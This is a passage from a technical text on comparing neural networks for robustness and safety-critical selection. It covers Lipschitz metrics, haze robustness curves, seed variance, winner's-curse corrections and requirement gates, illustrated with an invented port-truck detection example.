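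### DeepQuant and the Lipschitz metric

*Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks* introduced DeepQuant, a tool that measures how steeply a network's confidence can fall. Let s(x) be the network's confidence in its first choice minus its confidence in the runner-up. The Lipschitz metric Q is the largest change in s per unit of distance between x and any other input within distance d:

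Q = max |s(x) − s(x′)| / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ with 0 < ‖x − x′‖ ≤ d.

Q is a local version of the Lipschitz constant used in fast certification, so the runner-up cannot overtake the first choice before the distance

r = s(x) / Q.

For example, if the network is 90% confident in "3" and 10% confident in "8", s is 0.8. If Q is 40, r is 0.02, so changing every pixel by up to 0.02 cannot change the network's answer from "3" to "8". This holds only if r is no larger than d, because Q applies only within that distance. The result also covers only the runner-up, so to rule out a switch to a third class, the designer has to repeat the calculation for every other class and take the smallest radius.

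DeepQuant looks for Q by direct search. It tests inputs one step away from the best one so far, moves when it finds a steeper slope, and halves the step when it doesn't. The method needs no gradients and works on large networks, but it can get stuck on a local peak. It can therefore underestimate Q but never overestimate it. If the true Q in the example were 50, r would be 0.016, and the tool's 0.02 would be too large. Guaranteeing that r is conservative would require the true Q, although the DeepQuant paper presents r as a conservative estimate with a guarantee. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) argues that complete verification is a faithful way to compare the robustness of two networks, and that incomplete methods may not reveal a network's true level of robustness.

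The DeepQuant paper compares six MNIST networks, from the shallow DNN-1 to the deep DNN-6. Its table calls the results robustness values without saying whether high or low is better. The recommendations make sense only if low is better, which fits Q. The last three columns below are calculated from the first two:

| Network | Mean value (Q) | Test accuracy | Errors per 10,000 images | Radius if s = 1 | On the Pareto front |
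|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNN-1 | 60.63 | 97.75% | 225 | 0.016 | No |
| DNN-2 | 32.16 | 97.95% | 205 | 0.031 | Yes |
| DNN-3 | 83.97 | 98.38% | 162 | 0.012 | No |
| DNN-4 | 53.73 | 99.06% | 94 | 0.019 | Yes |
| DNN-5 | 59.52 | 99.16% | 84 | 0.017 | Yes |
| DNN-6 | 77.48 | 99.41% | 59 | 0.013 | Yes |

The designer finds the Pareto front by comparing each network with all the others. DNN-1 is not on the front because DNN-2 is more accurate and has a lower Q. DNN-3 is not on it either, because DNN-4, DNN-5 and DNN-6 are each more accurate and have a lower Q. Among the remaining four, every gain in accuracy comes with a higher Q, so the designer cannot choose between them from the table alone. The front also depends on the criteria. For example, if speed also mattered and the shallow DNN-1 were the fastest, it would be on the front.

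The paper recommends DNN-6 for non-critical uses that need high accuracy, DNN-2 for safety-critical uses, and DNN-4 or DNN-5 as a balance. DNN-2's advantage is that it has by far the lowest mean and the lowest value on each of the five images in the table. But it misclassifies 205 of 10,000 unaltered images, more than twice as many as DNN-4. Safety-critical uses differ in which kind of error is more dangerous. If small hostile changes to pixels are not a credible hazard, errors on unaltered images matter more and DNN-2 is the wrong choice.

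The evidence for the ranking is also weak. The text describes a random choice of 100 images, but the printed means are exactly the averages for the five images shown. On those five, DNN-1 ranges from 30 to 94, and DNN-5 beats DNN-4 on one image despite having a worse mean. A separate check is needed to determine whether such gaps could be due to chance.

Ranking by Q alone also leaves out s. Suppose one network has s = 0.9 and Q = 45, and another has s = 0.3 and Q = 30. The second has the lower Q, but its radius is 0.01, half that of the first. Designers should therefore compare the networks' radii on each image.

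The choice of distance can also change which network ranks as most robust. Both this study and the 2018 one tested the same five ImageNet architectures, each on a single image. VGG-16 was the most robust by pixel count (15, compared with 2 for AlexNet), and ResNet-50 was the most robust by L-infinity distance within a small square of the image. AlexNet came last both times. Because each test used only one image, the choice of distance may not be the only reason the rankings differ, and neither result is a sound basis for choosing between VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

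### Haze and the search for the failure level

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, moved the comparison from small pixel changes to contextual perturbations such as haze, blur and changes in contrast. They model haze by mixing each pixel x with a haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε) × x + ε × C.

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a solid colour. White haze at ε = 0.5 raises a pixel value of 0.2 to 0.6 and one of 0.8 to 0.9, so the difference between them falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

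For each image that a network classifies correctly, a binary search looks for the haze level ε at which it fails. The search tries ε = 0.5 first, then 0.75 if the network is still right or 0.25 if it is wrong. Each step halves the remaining interval, so nine steps narrow it to less than 0.002. For the study's 4,110 traffic sign images, that takes about 37,000 runs per network, compared with 2 million to check 500 haze levels for every image. These failure levels give the robustness curve, because accuracy at a given ε is the share of images whose failure level is higher.

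This shortcut assumes that a network that fails at one haze level also fails at all higher levels. One network violated this assumption on a CIFAR-10 picture of a truck. A verifier proved that it misclassified the truck as an automobile at ε = 0.0723, but it was correct at 0.18 and failed again at 0.365. The binary search found that the network was correct at 0.25, ignored all lower levels, and reported 0.365, which was five times too high. On 30 traffic sign images, the search and the verifier gave the same result every time for both networks tested, so such cases may be uncommon. A designer can catch many of them without a verifier by also testing evenly spaced levels, and steps of 0.05 would have been small enough to catch this one.

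### Where the curves cross

The traffic sign study compared six networks that distinguish seven speed limits. On clear images, the small networks 1A and 1B had accuracies of 81.6% and 84.7%, the larger networks 2A and 2B had 86.8% and 86.6%, and the convolutional networks 3A and 3B had 98.8% and 98.4%.

Network 3A is the most accurate on clear images and in most haze, but 3B becomes more accurate at an ε of about 0.7. Among the four simpler networks, 2A is the most accurate on clear images, but its accuracy falls so fast that others are more accurate in even a little haze. A designer who chose between 2A and 2B by their 0.2-point difference on clear images would pick the one that haze affects more.

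Whether the crossing at 0.7 matters depends on how thick the haze gets, and ε has no physical unit. For fog, a designer can convert it. Visibility V is conventionally the distance over which fog lets through 5% of a beam of light, so an object at distance D appears with

ε = 1 − 0.05^(D/V).

A person 40 metres from the port truck, in fog with a visibility of 100 metres, corresponds to an ε of 0.70, and a person at 20 metres to an ε of 0.45. If visibility drops to 80 metres, ε at 40 metres rises to 0.78. If two candidates for the truck had the same curves as 3A and 3B, the first would be better at close range and the second would be better at the limit of the requirement and beyond. The designer would therefore compare them mainly at ε values around 0.7.

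*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed curves as an alternative to scores at a single perturbation size and examined how they depend on the choice of distance. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) then proved that two curves can cross any number of times. For any two finite sets of perturbation sizes with no sizes in common, one can construct a data set and two classifiers, both perfect on unaltered data, such that the first is better at every size in one set and the second is better at every size in the other. Testing at a few sizes therefore cannot rule out a crossing between those sizes, and the team should test at more closely spaced sizes where two curves are near each other. The proof uses artificial data, so it does not show that real networks behave this erratically.

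A single curve also hides the effect of the fog's brightness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) compares two drone detectors at several fog densities and three brightnesses. Brighter fog harmed both detectors more. The detector trained on foggy images scored slightly lower than the ordinary one in clear conditions but higher at every fog density and brightness tested, so their curves do not cross within the fog range. Yet its score fell from 0.515 in clear conditions to 0.093 in the densest fog. It is clearly the better candidate for foggy sites, but it may still be far too weak to meet a requirement there.

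When the curves cross, Paterson and colleagues suggest switching networks as the haze thickens. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) also favours a small set of detectors for different fog densities. However, switching changes the design of the whole system.

### Comparing class by class

Accuracy over all seven speed limits hides large differences between them. In the *DeepCert* study, haze hardly affected either convolutional network's accuracy on 50 km/h signs. This is not evidence of robustness, because both networks classify solid-colour images as 50 km/h. In total haze, they therefore classify every 50 km/h sign correctly and every other sign incorrectly. Since 50 km/h signs make up 750 of the 4,110 test images, overall accuracy is still about 18% when the signs are completely hidden.

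This default answer could be dangerous, because a vehicle that reads a hidden 30 km/h sign as 50 km/h would drive too fast. Similarly, a person detector could be dangerous if it outputs "no person" whenever the image shows only fog, yet its accuracy on images without people would be perfect in any weather. A designer can expose such defaults by running every candidate on blank images.

The networks also differ on the other classes. Network 3B is more robust to haze on 30 km/h signs, and 3A is more robust on 70 km/h signs, where 3B fails on several images in only slight haze. Paterson and colleagues advise engineers to look for features these outliers share, which could guide retraining. If misreading a 30 km/h sign is the worst hazard, the curve for that class should count for more than the overall curve.

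### Comparing on the perturbation that matters

Network 3A leads for most of the haze range, but 3B is better under the contrast perturbation, and 2B, which copes fairly well with haze, does badly under it. The formulas help explain why. The contrast perturbation is

x′ = (x − 0.5ε) / (1 − ε), cut off at 0 and 1.

The contrast perturbation makes bright pixels brighter and dark pixels darker. Apart from the cut-off, it is the exact inverse of mixing in grey haze with C = 0.5. Because haze pushes pixel values together, a network can easily cope with one and not the other. The label "contrast" alone could mislead a designer worried about washed-out images, because the test covers the opposite problem.

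The gap is wider still between haze and the L-infinity distance. For networks 1A and 1B, the researchers used a verifier to find the smallest L-infinity change and the lowest haze level that caused an error. They published six of the 30 images, including these four:

| Image | L-infinity: 1A | L-infinity: 1B | Haze: 1A | Haze: 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |
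| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.752 |

On image 4, network 1B withstands three times as large an L-infinity change as 1A, but 1A withstands more haze. Image 52 shows the same reversal, although the paper's text describes it backwards. On images 114 and 47, the two networks have equal L-infinity results, but 1A withstands more haze on one image and 1B on the other. The L-infinity distance depends on the most damaging combination of small changes, whereas haze shifts all pixels towards one colour. The published images are a selection, so they show that reversals happen but not how often.

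Evidence from larger networks agrees. Hesse and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness to attack and robustness to corruptions such as blur, noise and fog. They also compared 11 ordinary networks with adversarially trained versions:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 82% | 74% |
| Correct answers kept under attack | 12% | 52% |
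| Correct answers kept under corruptions | 66% | 62% |

Multiplying the first and third rows gives a rough accuracy under corruptions of 54% for ordinary training and 46% for adversarial training. A team that chose the adversarially trained version to improve performance in fog would probably get a worse network.

A combined score can hide this difference. Hesse and colleagues rank the networks by expressing each of nine qualities as a distance from the average network, in standard deviations, and taking a weighted mean. Users can change the weights, but by default robustness to corruptions counts for one eighteenth of the total and the number of parameters for one sixth. The top-ranked network, EVA02-B/14, is the least robust to attack of the top five.

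### Retained accuracy and actual accuracy

Comparing networks by the share of performance they retain favours those that perform worse to begin with, as the earlier noise tests showed. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), ABMIL kept 96% of its performance under common corruptions, while ZACH-ViT kept 92%. But ABMIL had a weaker baseline on most data sets, and ZACH-ViT ranked first in absolute performance under corruptions.

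*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applied 49 types of corruption to images and found a similar disagreement among models that answer questions about them. The Qwen models tended to make fewer errors in absolute terms, but the InternVL3.5 models lost a smaller share of the accuracy that the image had added. The relative measure is useful for research because such models can guess some answers from the question alone. For the port truck, the designer should compare absolute miss rates.

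### Driving models in 2026

The largest of these comparisons on a driving task is by Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GWMDriveVLA*. The models in it are far larger than the traffic sign networks. Most of them build on models trained on images and text, and they plan a vehicle's path for the next four seconds from camera images. A simulator scores each path from 0 to 100 for collisions, leaving the drivable area, progress, time to collision and comfort. All models received the same 12,146 scenes with the same simulated corruptions. These are some of the average scores:

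| Model | Clean images | Heavy compression | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveBase+ | 91.27 | 90.43 | 89.33 | 86.02 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 90.91 | 89.77 | 88.70 | 85.09 |
| Qwen-Drive | 90.50 | 86.54 | 89.01 | 88.72 |
| WAM-Flow | 90.35 | 88.29 | 82.57 | 78.28 |
| AutoVLA | 89.48 | 82.87 | 59.22 | 56.87 |
| OneVL | 88.93 | 88.05 | 86.19 | 86.13 |

The six models score within 2.4 points of each other on clean images, but the gap between the best and worst grows to almost 32 points in snow. AutoVLA would look like a reasonable candidate on a clean test, but it loses more than 30 points in fog. Qwen-Drive is the best of the six in snow but the second worst under compression, so a team in a snowy region would rank it much higher than a team whose cameras send heavily compressed images.

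Fu and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how much the order changed. It is the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that reverse. Eleven models form 55 pairs. Under noise, four pairs reversed, so the correlation was 0.85. In snow, 17 reversed, so it was (38 − 17) / 55, or 0.38. A test with noise would therefore have added little to the clean ranking, while a test with snow changed it substantially.

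The Pareto front for the four columns consists of DriveBase+, Qwen-Drive and OneVL. DriveBase+, which the researchers developed themselves, beats ReCogDrive-8B, WAM-Flow and AutoVLA in every column. OneVL is on the front only because it leads DriveBase+ by 0.11 points in snow. A new training run could erase that lead and remove OneVL from the front. Adding criteria makes it more common for candidates to stay on the front because of narrow leads, since a candidate needs to lead each rival on only one criterion. The designer should therefore check the size of a lead before keeping a candidate because of it.

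An early version of the model NoRD lost only 0.3 points on average under motion blur, compression and noise, less than any other model in the study's main comparison, but it scored only 76.57 on clean images. The researchers also ran a version of the blank-image test, replacing every camera image with plain grey. The early NoRD lost 18.6 points, while AutoVLA and an earlier version of DriveBase+ lost between 43 and 50. NoRD was less sensitive to damaged images partly because it relied less on images.

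## Checking that a difference between networks is real

A lead as small as OneVL's in snow may come from the scenes in the test or from a lucky training run. A larger lead can also mislead if the attack used to measure it stopped too early, or if a team tried many networks and reported only the best score. Each problem needs its own check.

### Too few inputs

*Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks* prints results for five images. Its measure Q is lower for more robust networks, and DNN-4 has a lower average than DNN-5. Both networks received the same images, so a designer can subtract one result from the other on each image:

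| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNN-5 minus DNN-4 | 11.6 | 7.8 | 12.9 | −5.7 | 2.3 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| DNN-4 minus DNN-2 | 6.8 | 24.8 | 50.1 | 20.0 | 6.1 | 21.6 | 8.0 |

The standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of images. For DNN-5 and DNN-4, that is 7.6 / √5, or 3.4, and the mean difference is 1.7 times as large. By the t-distribution for five values, two equally robust networks would show a gap at least this large about 16% of the time (p ≈ 0.16), so the difference is not enough to conclude that DNN-4 is better. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3.6 to 15.2, which is too wide to conclude that the two are equal.

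The evidence for choosing DNN-2 over DNN-4 is stronger but still borderline (p ≈ 0.05), with an interval from −0.7 to 43.8. Six networks form 15 pairs, so a designer who tests every pair at the 5% level would find 0.75 false differences on average if all six were equally robust.

Comparing the networks image by image helps because some images are hard for both. DNN-4 and DNN-5 both had their worst results on image 3, for example, and subtracting one network's result from the other's removes that shared difficulty. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would have given a standard error of 8.9 instead of 3.4. With 100 images and the same spread in the differences, the standard error would fall to 0.8, and a gap of 5.8 would be beyond reasonable doubt.

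When each result is simply right or wrong, only the cases on which the networks disagree help show which is better. Suppose the port truck's two candidates face the same 1,000 independent encounters with people in fog. Network A detects 930 and network B 950. Both detect the person in 915 encounters, only A does in 15, and only B does in 35. If the networks were equally good, each of the 50 disagreements would be as likely to favour A as B, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 35 (the p-value) would be 0.007. A test that ignored the pairing would give a p-value of 0.06. The 95% confidence interval for B's lead is 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points. This interval is more useful than the p-value because the designer can judge whether a lead of that size matters.

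### Networks that differ only in their random seed

A random seed is the number from which training software generates its random choices, such as the network's starting parameters. Le and Cao trained ten networks to classify MNIST digits and ten to detect frost in pictures of the surface of Mars. The networks in each group differed only in their seed. Training stopped once a network reached 99.4% accuracy on the digits or 84% on the Mars pictures. Le and Cao then used a verifier to try to prove that each network in a group was robust on the same 100 test images.

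Accuracy hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points for the digits and 0.198 for Mars. Certified robustness varied far more. The last column below shows whether networks that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50, where 1 means perfect agreement:

| Images | Distance | Average certified share | Standard deviation between seeds | Correlation between halves |
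|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 0.99 |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 0.99 |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 0.97 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 0.83 |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 0.42 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 0.31 |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 0.46 |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 0.58 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 0.73 |

The best and worst digit networks were as much as 83 points apart. A team that trained one network for each of two architectures could therefore mistake a lucky seed for a better architecture.

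The spread looks less extreme when expressed as a distance. Around 0.007, the average certified share of the digit networks falls by about 30 points for every additional 0.001 of distance. A standard deviation of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.001, or about 14%, in the distance a network withstands. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) supports this reading. It trained MNIST networks with five seeds and measured how large a change an adversarial search needed. The results varied less between seeds for a single image than between images for a single seed. This is another reason to compare certified shares at several distances.

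On Mars, some of the spread comes from the test images rather than the seeds. At a correlation of 0.31, a network that leads the average by 10 points on one half of the images will lead by only about 3 on the other. These correlations are very uncertain because each is based on ten networks. The 95% interval around 0.31 runs from −0.40 to 0.79. For the digits at 0.007, it runs from 0.94 to almost 1, so the contrast between the two data sets is probably real, but the exact Mars figures are unreliable. The study also used only one small architecture.

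Le and Cao compare their results with 11 papers that propose ways to raise certified robustness. The papers' largest improvements range from 2 to 10 points, and none has a confidence interval. Le and Cao consider these improvements unconvincing because the largest standard deviations, 28.9 and 11.8, are larger than all of them. The missing intervals are a weakness, but the comparison is too harsh. The 11.8 is the highest of six standard deviations for Mars, and five of the 11 improvements are larger than the other five. The ten networks were also trained in the ordinary way, and networks trained to be easy to verify may vary by a different amount.

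If seeds matter so much, the team could train ten networks with different seeds and keep the best. Le and Cao object that this is tuning after validation. They also doubt that a network has learned the structure of its task if a new seed can change its robustness so much. The team could reply that the truck will use one particular network, and a proof about that network holds however they found it. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, also regards choosing the best seed on validation data as ordinary model selection, like choosing a learning rate.

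The reply is correct for the images that the verifier has checked, but the designer also needs to know whether the best network would keep its lead on new images. That depends on the task. The best digit network would have kept nearly all of its lead, but the best Mars network could have lost most of it. Choosing the best seed is therefore reasonable if the team confirms the result on images that it didn't use to make the choice.

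A lucky seed's advantage may not carry over when the network is retrained, so a team that expects to retrain should compare each architecture's typical results over several seeds. Bethard warns that varying only the seed still covers a small part of the range of networks an architecture can produce, and recommends varying the other training settings too.

### An attack that stops too early

A team can give every candidate the same attack budget and still get a misleading ranking. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 pretrained image encoders, which turn an image into a list of features, each with a simple classifier trained on top. The researchers attacked the same 994 photographs with projected gradient descent, using 10 steps and then 200, with five restarts for each of two step sizes. The attacks could change each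 photograph by an L2 distance of at most 0.25. An answer survived the attack if the correct class still outscored the class that had originally come second.

ViT-B/16 kept 60.1% of its correct answers under the short attack but only 8.4% under the long one, while DINO ViT-S/16 lost 2.0 points. Of the 42 encoders, 17 lost at least 20 points. The rank correlation between an encoder's score under the short attack and its loss from the short attack to the long one was −0.006, so the short score did not predict which encoders would lose the most.

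The record of the short attack did contain a useful warning, which the researchers call drift. It measures how much more damage ten steps do than one:

drift = (D₁₀ − D₁) / L.

D₁ and D₁₀ are the reductions in the decision margin after one and ten steps of the attack, and L is the one-step reduction predicted by the gradient at the original image. Suppose the margin is 3.0, L is 2.0, D₁ is 1.6 and D₁₀ is 2.8. After ten steps the network's answer is unchanged, with a margin of 0.2 left, but the drift, (D₁₀ − D₁)/L, is 0.6. The last nine steps reduced the margin by 1.2, and a further reduction of only 0.2 would bring it to zero, so a longer attack may well succeed.

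An encoder's median drift had a rank correlation of 0.81 with its later loss (95% interval 0.42 to 0.95, allowing for similarities within families of encoders). If a team had time to run the long attack on only 11 encoders, choosing those with the highest drift would have caught 11 of the 17 fragile ones. Choosing those with the best short scores would have caught five, about as many as a random choice. Testing fewer encoders matters because the long attack raised the recorded computing time from about 2 to 41 GPU-hours.

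The longer attack did not lower the scores of four encoders with robust training. Their margins were very large relative to the small permitted distance, so a longer attack might still lower their scores at a larger distance. Giving every network the same number of attack steps is fair only if that number is large enough for all of them. For its finalists, a team should therefore keep increasing the number of steps until every score stops falling, then try a different kind of attack.

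### Why the best score is too high

Choosing the highest score introduces an error of its own. Suppose a team tests ten networks in fog, each on its own 500 independent images, and each network is truly right 90% of the time. The standard error of each score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.34 percentage points. The best score lies less than z standard errors above 90% only if all ten scores do, which has the probability

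P(best < z) = Φ(z)¹⁰.

This probability is one half when Φ(z) is 0.933, which gives z = 1.50. The average of the best score is slightly higher, at 1.54 standard errors above 90%, so the team should expect its winner to score 90 + 1.54 × 1.34, or about 92%, even though it is no better than the others. If the requirement were 92%, at least one of the ten would reach it more than half the time, and the team would approve a network that doesn't meet it.

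The error grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks with the square root of the number of images:

| Equal networks, each 90% robust | Expected excess with 500 images each | Expected excess with 5,000 images each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 points | 0.2 points |
| 5 | 1.6 points | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 2.1 points | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 3.4 points | 1.1 points |

Real differences between the networks reduce the excess, because the winner is then more likely to be good and not just lucky. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a general formula:

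excess = (1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and κ is 1.54 for ten candidates. If the ten networks' true scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, σ would be 2.4 and h² would be 0.69, so the excess would fall to about 1.2 points. *Valuing Winners* (2026) found the same pattern in simulations. The error was largest for small samples and near-ties, and faded when one candidate was clearly ahead.

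Testing all ten networks on the same 500 images also reduces the excess. If the set happens to contain many easy images, all the scores rise together, which does not help any one network to win. If the correlation between any two networks' results on an image is r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = 0.5, the expected excess for ten equal networks falls from 2.1 to 1.5 points. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers are highly similar and that a shared test set therefore stays useful for longer. But an easy test set still raises every score, so all ten networks can appear to meet a requirement that none of them meets.

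In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured how much picking the best-scoring model inflates its score on 14 public benchmarks, most of them for language models. They split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, picked the best model on one half and tested it on the other, and repeated this 200 times. The winner's score on the first half was too high by 2.38 points on average. A full benchmark has twice as many tasks, so the inflation should be about 30% smaller.

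Xu and colleagues also estimated the excess without setting tasks aside. Their method repeatedly draws a smaller random sample of the tasks, ranks the models again, and records how far each new winner's score in the sample exceeds its score on all the tasks. Scaling the average excess to the full number of tasks gives the correction, which reduced the error in the split test from 2.38 to 0.73 points. The repeated rankings also show which models the benchmark can't separate. On a programming benchmark with 500 tasks and 173 models, 13 models belonged to the leading group. A designer could use this method to draw up a shortlist, but it is less suitable for safety evidence because, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, it can correct too little or too much.

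A fresh test set is simpler and more reliable. Its images weren't used to choose the winning network, so the network's expected score on them is its true performance. In the example, the score would drop from about 92% to about 90%, with the usual sampling error. The team has to set the images aside before it compares the candidates, and the images must come from separate scenes, not from other frames of the same recordings.

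If the winner fails on the fresh set, the team needs new images to test the runner-up, because reusing the same ones would turn them into another selection set. Even with new images, each extra attempt is another chance for an inadequate network to pass. At 95% confidence, one inadequate network has up to a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of five passes is up to 23%. Testing each of the five at 99% confidence keeps that chance below 5%.

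### Choosing on clean or perturbed data

The result also depends on which data the team uses to choose a network. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) studied networks that forecast air quality, wind turbine output, transformer readings and road traffic from sensor data. They simulated eight sensor faults, including noise, drift and a stuck sensor, and tested seven methods for making forecasts more robust. For each method and data set, they trained several variants and kept the one with the lowest error on clean validation data.

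The researchers then repeated the choice using validation data with simulated faults, and kept the variant with the lowest error under its worst fault. This changed the choice in 18 of 28 cases and made some methods look considerably better. On the traffic data, one method that trains on related faults now reduced the ratio of worst-fault error to clean error by 0.065, up from 0.025. The broad conclusions were more stable. For three methods the researchers followed closely, the direction of the effect on this ratio stayed the same in 10 of 12 cases, and the two reversals were small.

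A designer who has to pick one network should therefore use perturbed data, since the variant that did best on clean data was often not the one that did best on perturbed data. The chosen network may, however, suit only the faults in the validation data. Windmann and colleagues chose on clean data in their main comparison because they wanted to know which methods are robust to faults not known in advance. The port truck's designer knows that fog will occur, but could keep one other perturbation out of the selection and use it only in the final test.

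The training seed mattered less here than in the certification study. Across three seeds, the ratio of worst-fault error to clean error varied by at most 0.118 for 18 of 20 combinations of architecture and data set. But on two of the four data sets, training on related faults helped with some seeds and hurt with others, so a team that used only one seed could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

### A protocol for the finalists

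The checks fit into a short procedure, which the team should write down before it sees any results:

1. State the measure, the perturbation and the smallest difference that would matter, such as one percentage point of missed people at 100 metres' visibility. Set aside the fresh test scenes.
2. Train each architecture with at least five seeds, and report all the results. For a ready-made network with only one version, draw conclusions about that network and not about its architecture.
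3. Run every candidate on the same scenes and compare them scene by scene. If the scenes come in groups, such as frames from one approach, count each group once.
4. Give a confidence interval for every difference. With many pairs, use a stricter level, such as 99.7% for each of 15 pairs, which keeps the chance of any false difference at about 5%.
5. If attacks are a credible hazard, lengthen the search until no finalist's score falls any further.
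6. Choose a winner on the selection data, then test it once on the fresh scenes. Compare this result with the requirement, and report it instead of the score that won the comparison.

If the interval for a difference includes both zero and differences large enough to matter, the team needs more scenes. If every difference in the interval is too small to matter, the candidates are equal for practical purposes, and the team can choose between them on other grounds, such as speed.

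## Turning the evidence into a decision

The order in which the designer applies the decision rules affects the result. The designer first rejects every candidate that fails a requirement, then drops any that another remaining candidate matches or beats on every criterion. The designer chooses among the rest by expected harm, or by safety margin if nobody can quantify the harm.

In an invented example, the port truck has one front camera, and its network must deliver a result within 200 milliseconds. The network must detect at least 98% of people in clear weather and at least 95% in fog with 100 metres' visibility. The team tested six networks on 5,000 independent encounters in clear weather and 1,000 in fog. A seventh network needed two side cameras, so the team rejected it without testing.

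| Network | Response time | Detected in clear weather | Detected in fog | Fog: lower 95% confidence limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90 ms | 99.6% | 91.0% | 89.4% | Fails in fog |
| D | 120 ms | 99.0% | 95.8% | 94.6% | Fails in fog |
| E | 150 ms | 98.6% | 97.5% | 96.5% | Passes |
| F | 160 ms | 98.5% | 96.9% | 95.8% | Passes |
| G | 140 ms | 98.9% | 96.4% | 95.3% | Passes |
| H | 340 ms | 99.5% | 98.4% | 97.6% | Too slow |

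### Gates

A gate is a requirement that a candidate must pass, however well it scores elsewhere. Network C detects the most people in clear weather, but that would not make up for failing to detect people in fog.

The team should compare the requirement with the lower confidence limit, not the measured rate. Network D detected 95.8% of people in fog, but its true rate could easily be below 95%. To pass under this rule, a network may miss at most 38 of the 1,000 people. Good networks often fail when the test is small. A network that truly detects 96% would pass only about 41% of the time with 1,000 encounters, but about 96% of the time with 5,000. A team that finds the rule too strict should run more tests.

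The main objection to gates is that they turn a small difference into a pass or a fail. A network just above the limit carries almost the same risk as one just below it, and the limit itself may rest on uncertain assumptions about how often fog occurs. But an assessor can see a stated limit and dispute it, which is much harder with a trade-off hidden in a score. If new evidence shows that the limit was wrong, the team can change it and record why.

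Gates can also leave no candidate. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied a similar rule for robots. The rule discards every action with a predicted safety violation, then takes the remaining action with the best task score. With five proposed actions, there were 268 decisions in which no action passed. This fell to three decisions with 30 actions and zero with 50. A larger pool of candidates helps, but the prediction in that study was imperfect, so an action could pass and still be unsafe. The reliability of a gate for networks likewise depends on the quality of its test.

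For response time, the team has to decide how often a result may be late. *MLPerf Automotive* (2025), an industry benchmark, uses the 99.9th percentile for safety-critical tasks, meaning the time within which 99.9% of results arrive. At ten results per second, a network that just meets its deadline at this percentile is late about once every 100 seconds, compared with once every two seconds at the 95th percentile. The stricter percentile needs more measurements, but the benchmark uses it partly because a run still takes only about a day.

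A fixed deadline is a simplification because the time available depends on the situation. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, Weng and Yun (2026) found that the best image resolution for a driving network changed with the scene and the available computing power. Their network can switch resolution while driving, and in simulation it had fewer collisions and lane departures than fixed-resolution versions. A designer who uses such a network should apply the gates to every resolution it can use.

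### How a weighted sum can pass an unsafe network

Many teams would combine the results into a single score instead:

score = w × (detection in clear weather) + (1 − w) × (detection in fog).

If the team sets w to 0.9 because fog is rare, C scores highest among the networks that respond in time, with 98.74, ahead of D (98.68), G (98.65) and E (98.49). The team would then choose C, which misses 9% of people in fog, almost twice the permitted share.

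This happens because the weights let a gain in clear weather make up for a loss in fog. One extra point in clear weather offsets w / (1 − w) points in fog, which is nine points when w is 0.9. With equal weights, E would win, but the problem would remain. A network with 100% in clear weather and 94% in fog would score 97.0, while one with 98% and 95.5% would score 96.75. The second network would lose even though it is the only one of the two that meets both requirements. Gains in clear weather can offset losses in fog unless clear weather has no weight.

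Bunzel did not combine accuracy and robustness into one score in *VanillaBench* because any such score hides information. *CP²N²* (2026), which describes a system for assigning tasks to different kinds of neural network hardware, likewise does not fold hard constraints into a single score. The system first excludes hardware that fails any hard constraint, recording the reason for each exclusion, and then ranks the rest by an ordered list of priorities. Its developers kept a weighted score only as a baseline.

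Weighted sums are legitimate for calculating expected harm, where the weights are frequencies and consequences that an assessor can check against weather records and accident data. The team should still calculate expected harm only for candidates that have passed the gates, because an average over all weather can hide a failure in fog.

### Gates in practice: TRIAGE

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, tested gates on real decisions about driving models. They considered a team that owns a vehicle and wants to install a publicly available model on it. The model may do worse there than on its benchmark because the vehicle's sensors miss something it needs, because its output arrives too late, or because the local roads differ from its training data. Further training can repair only the last of these problems. Their procedure, TRIAGE, has five stages:

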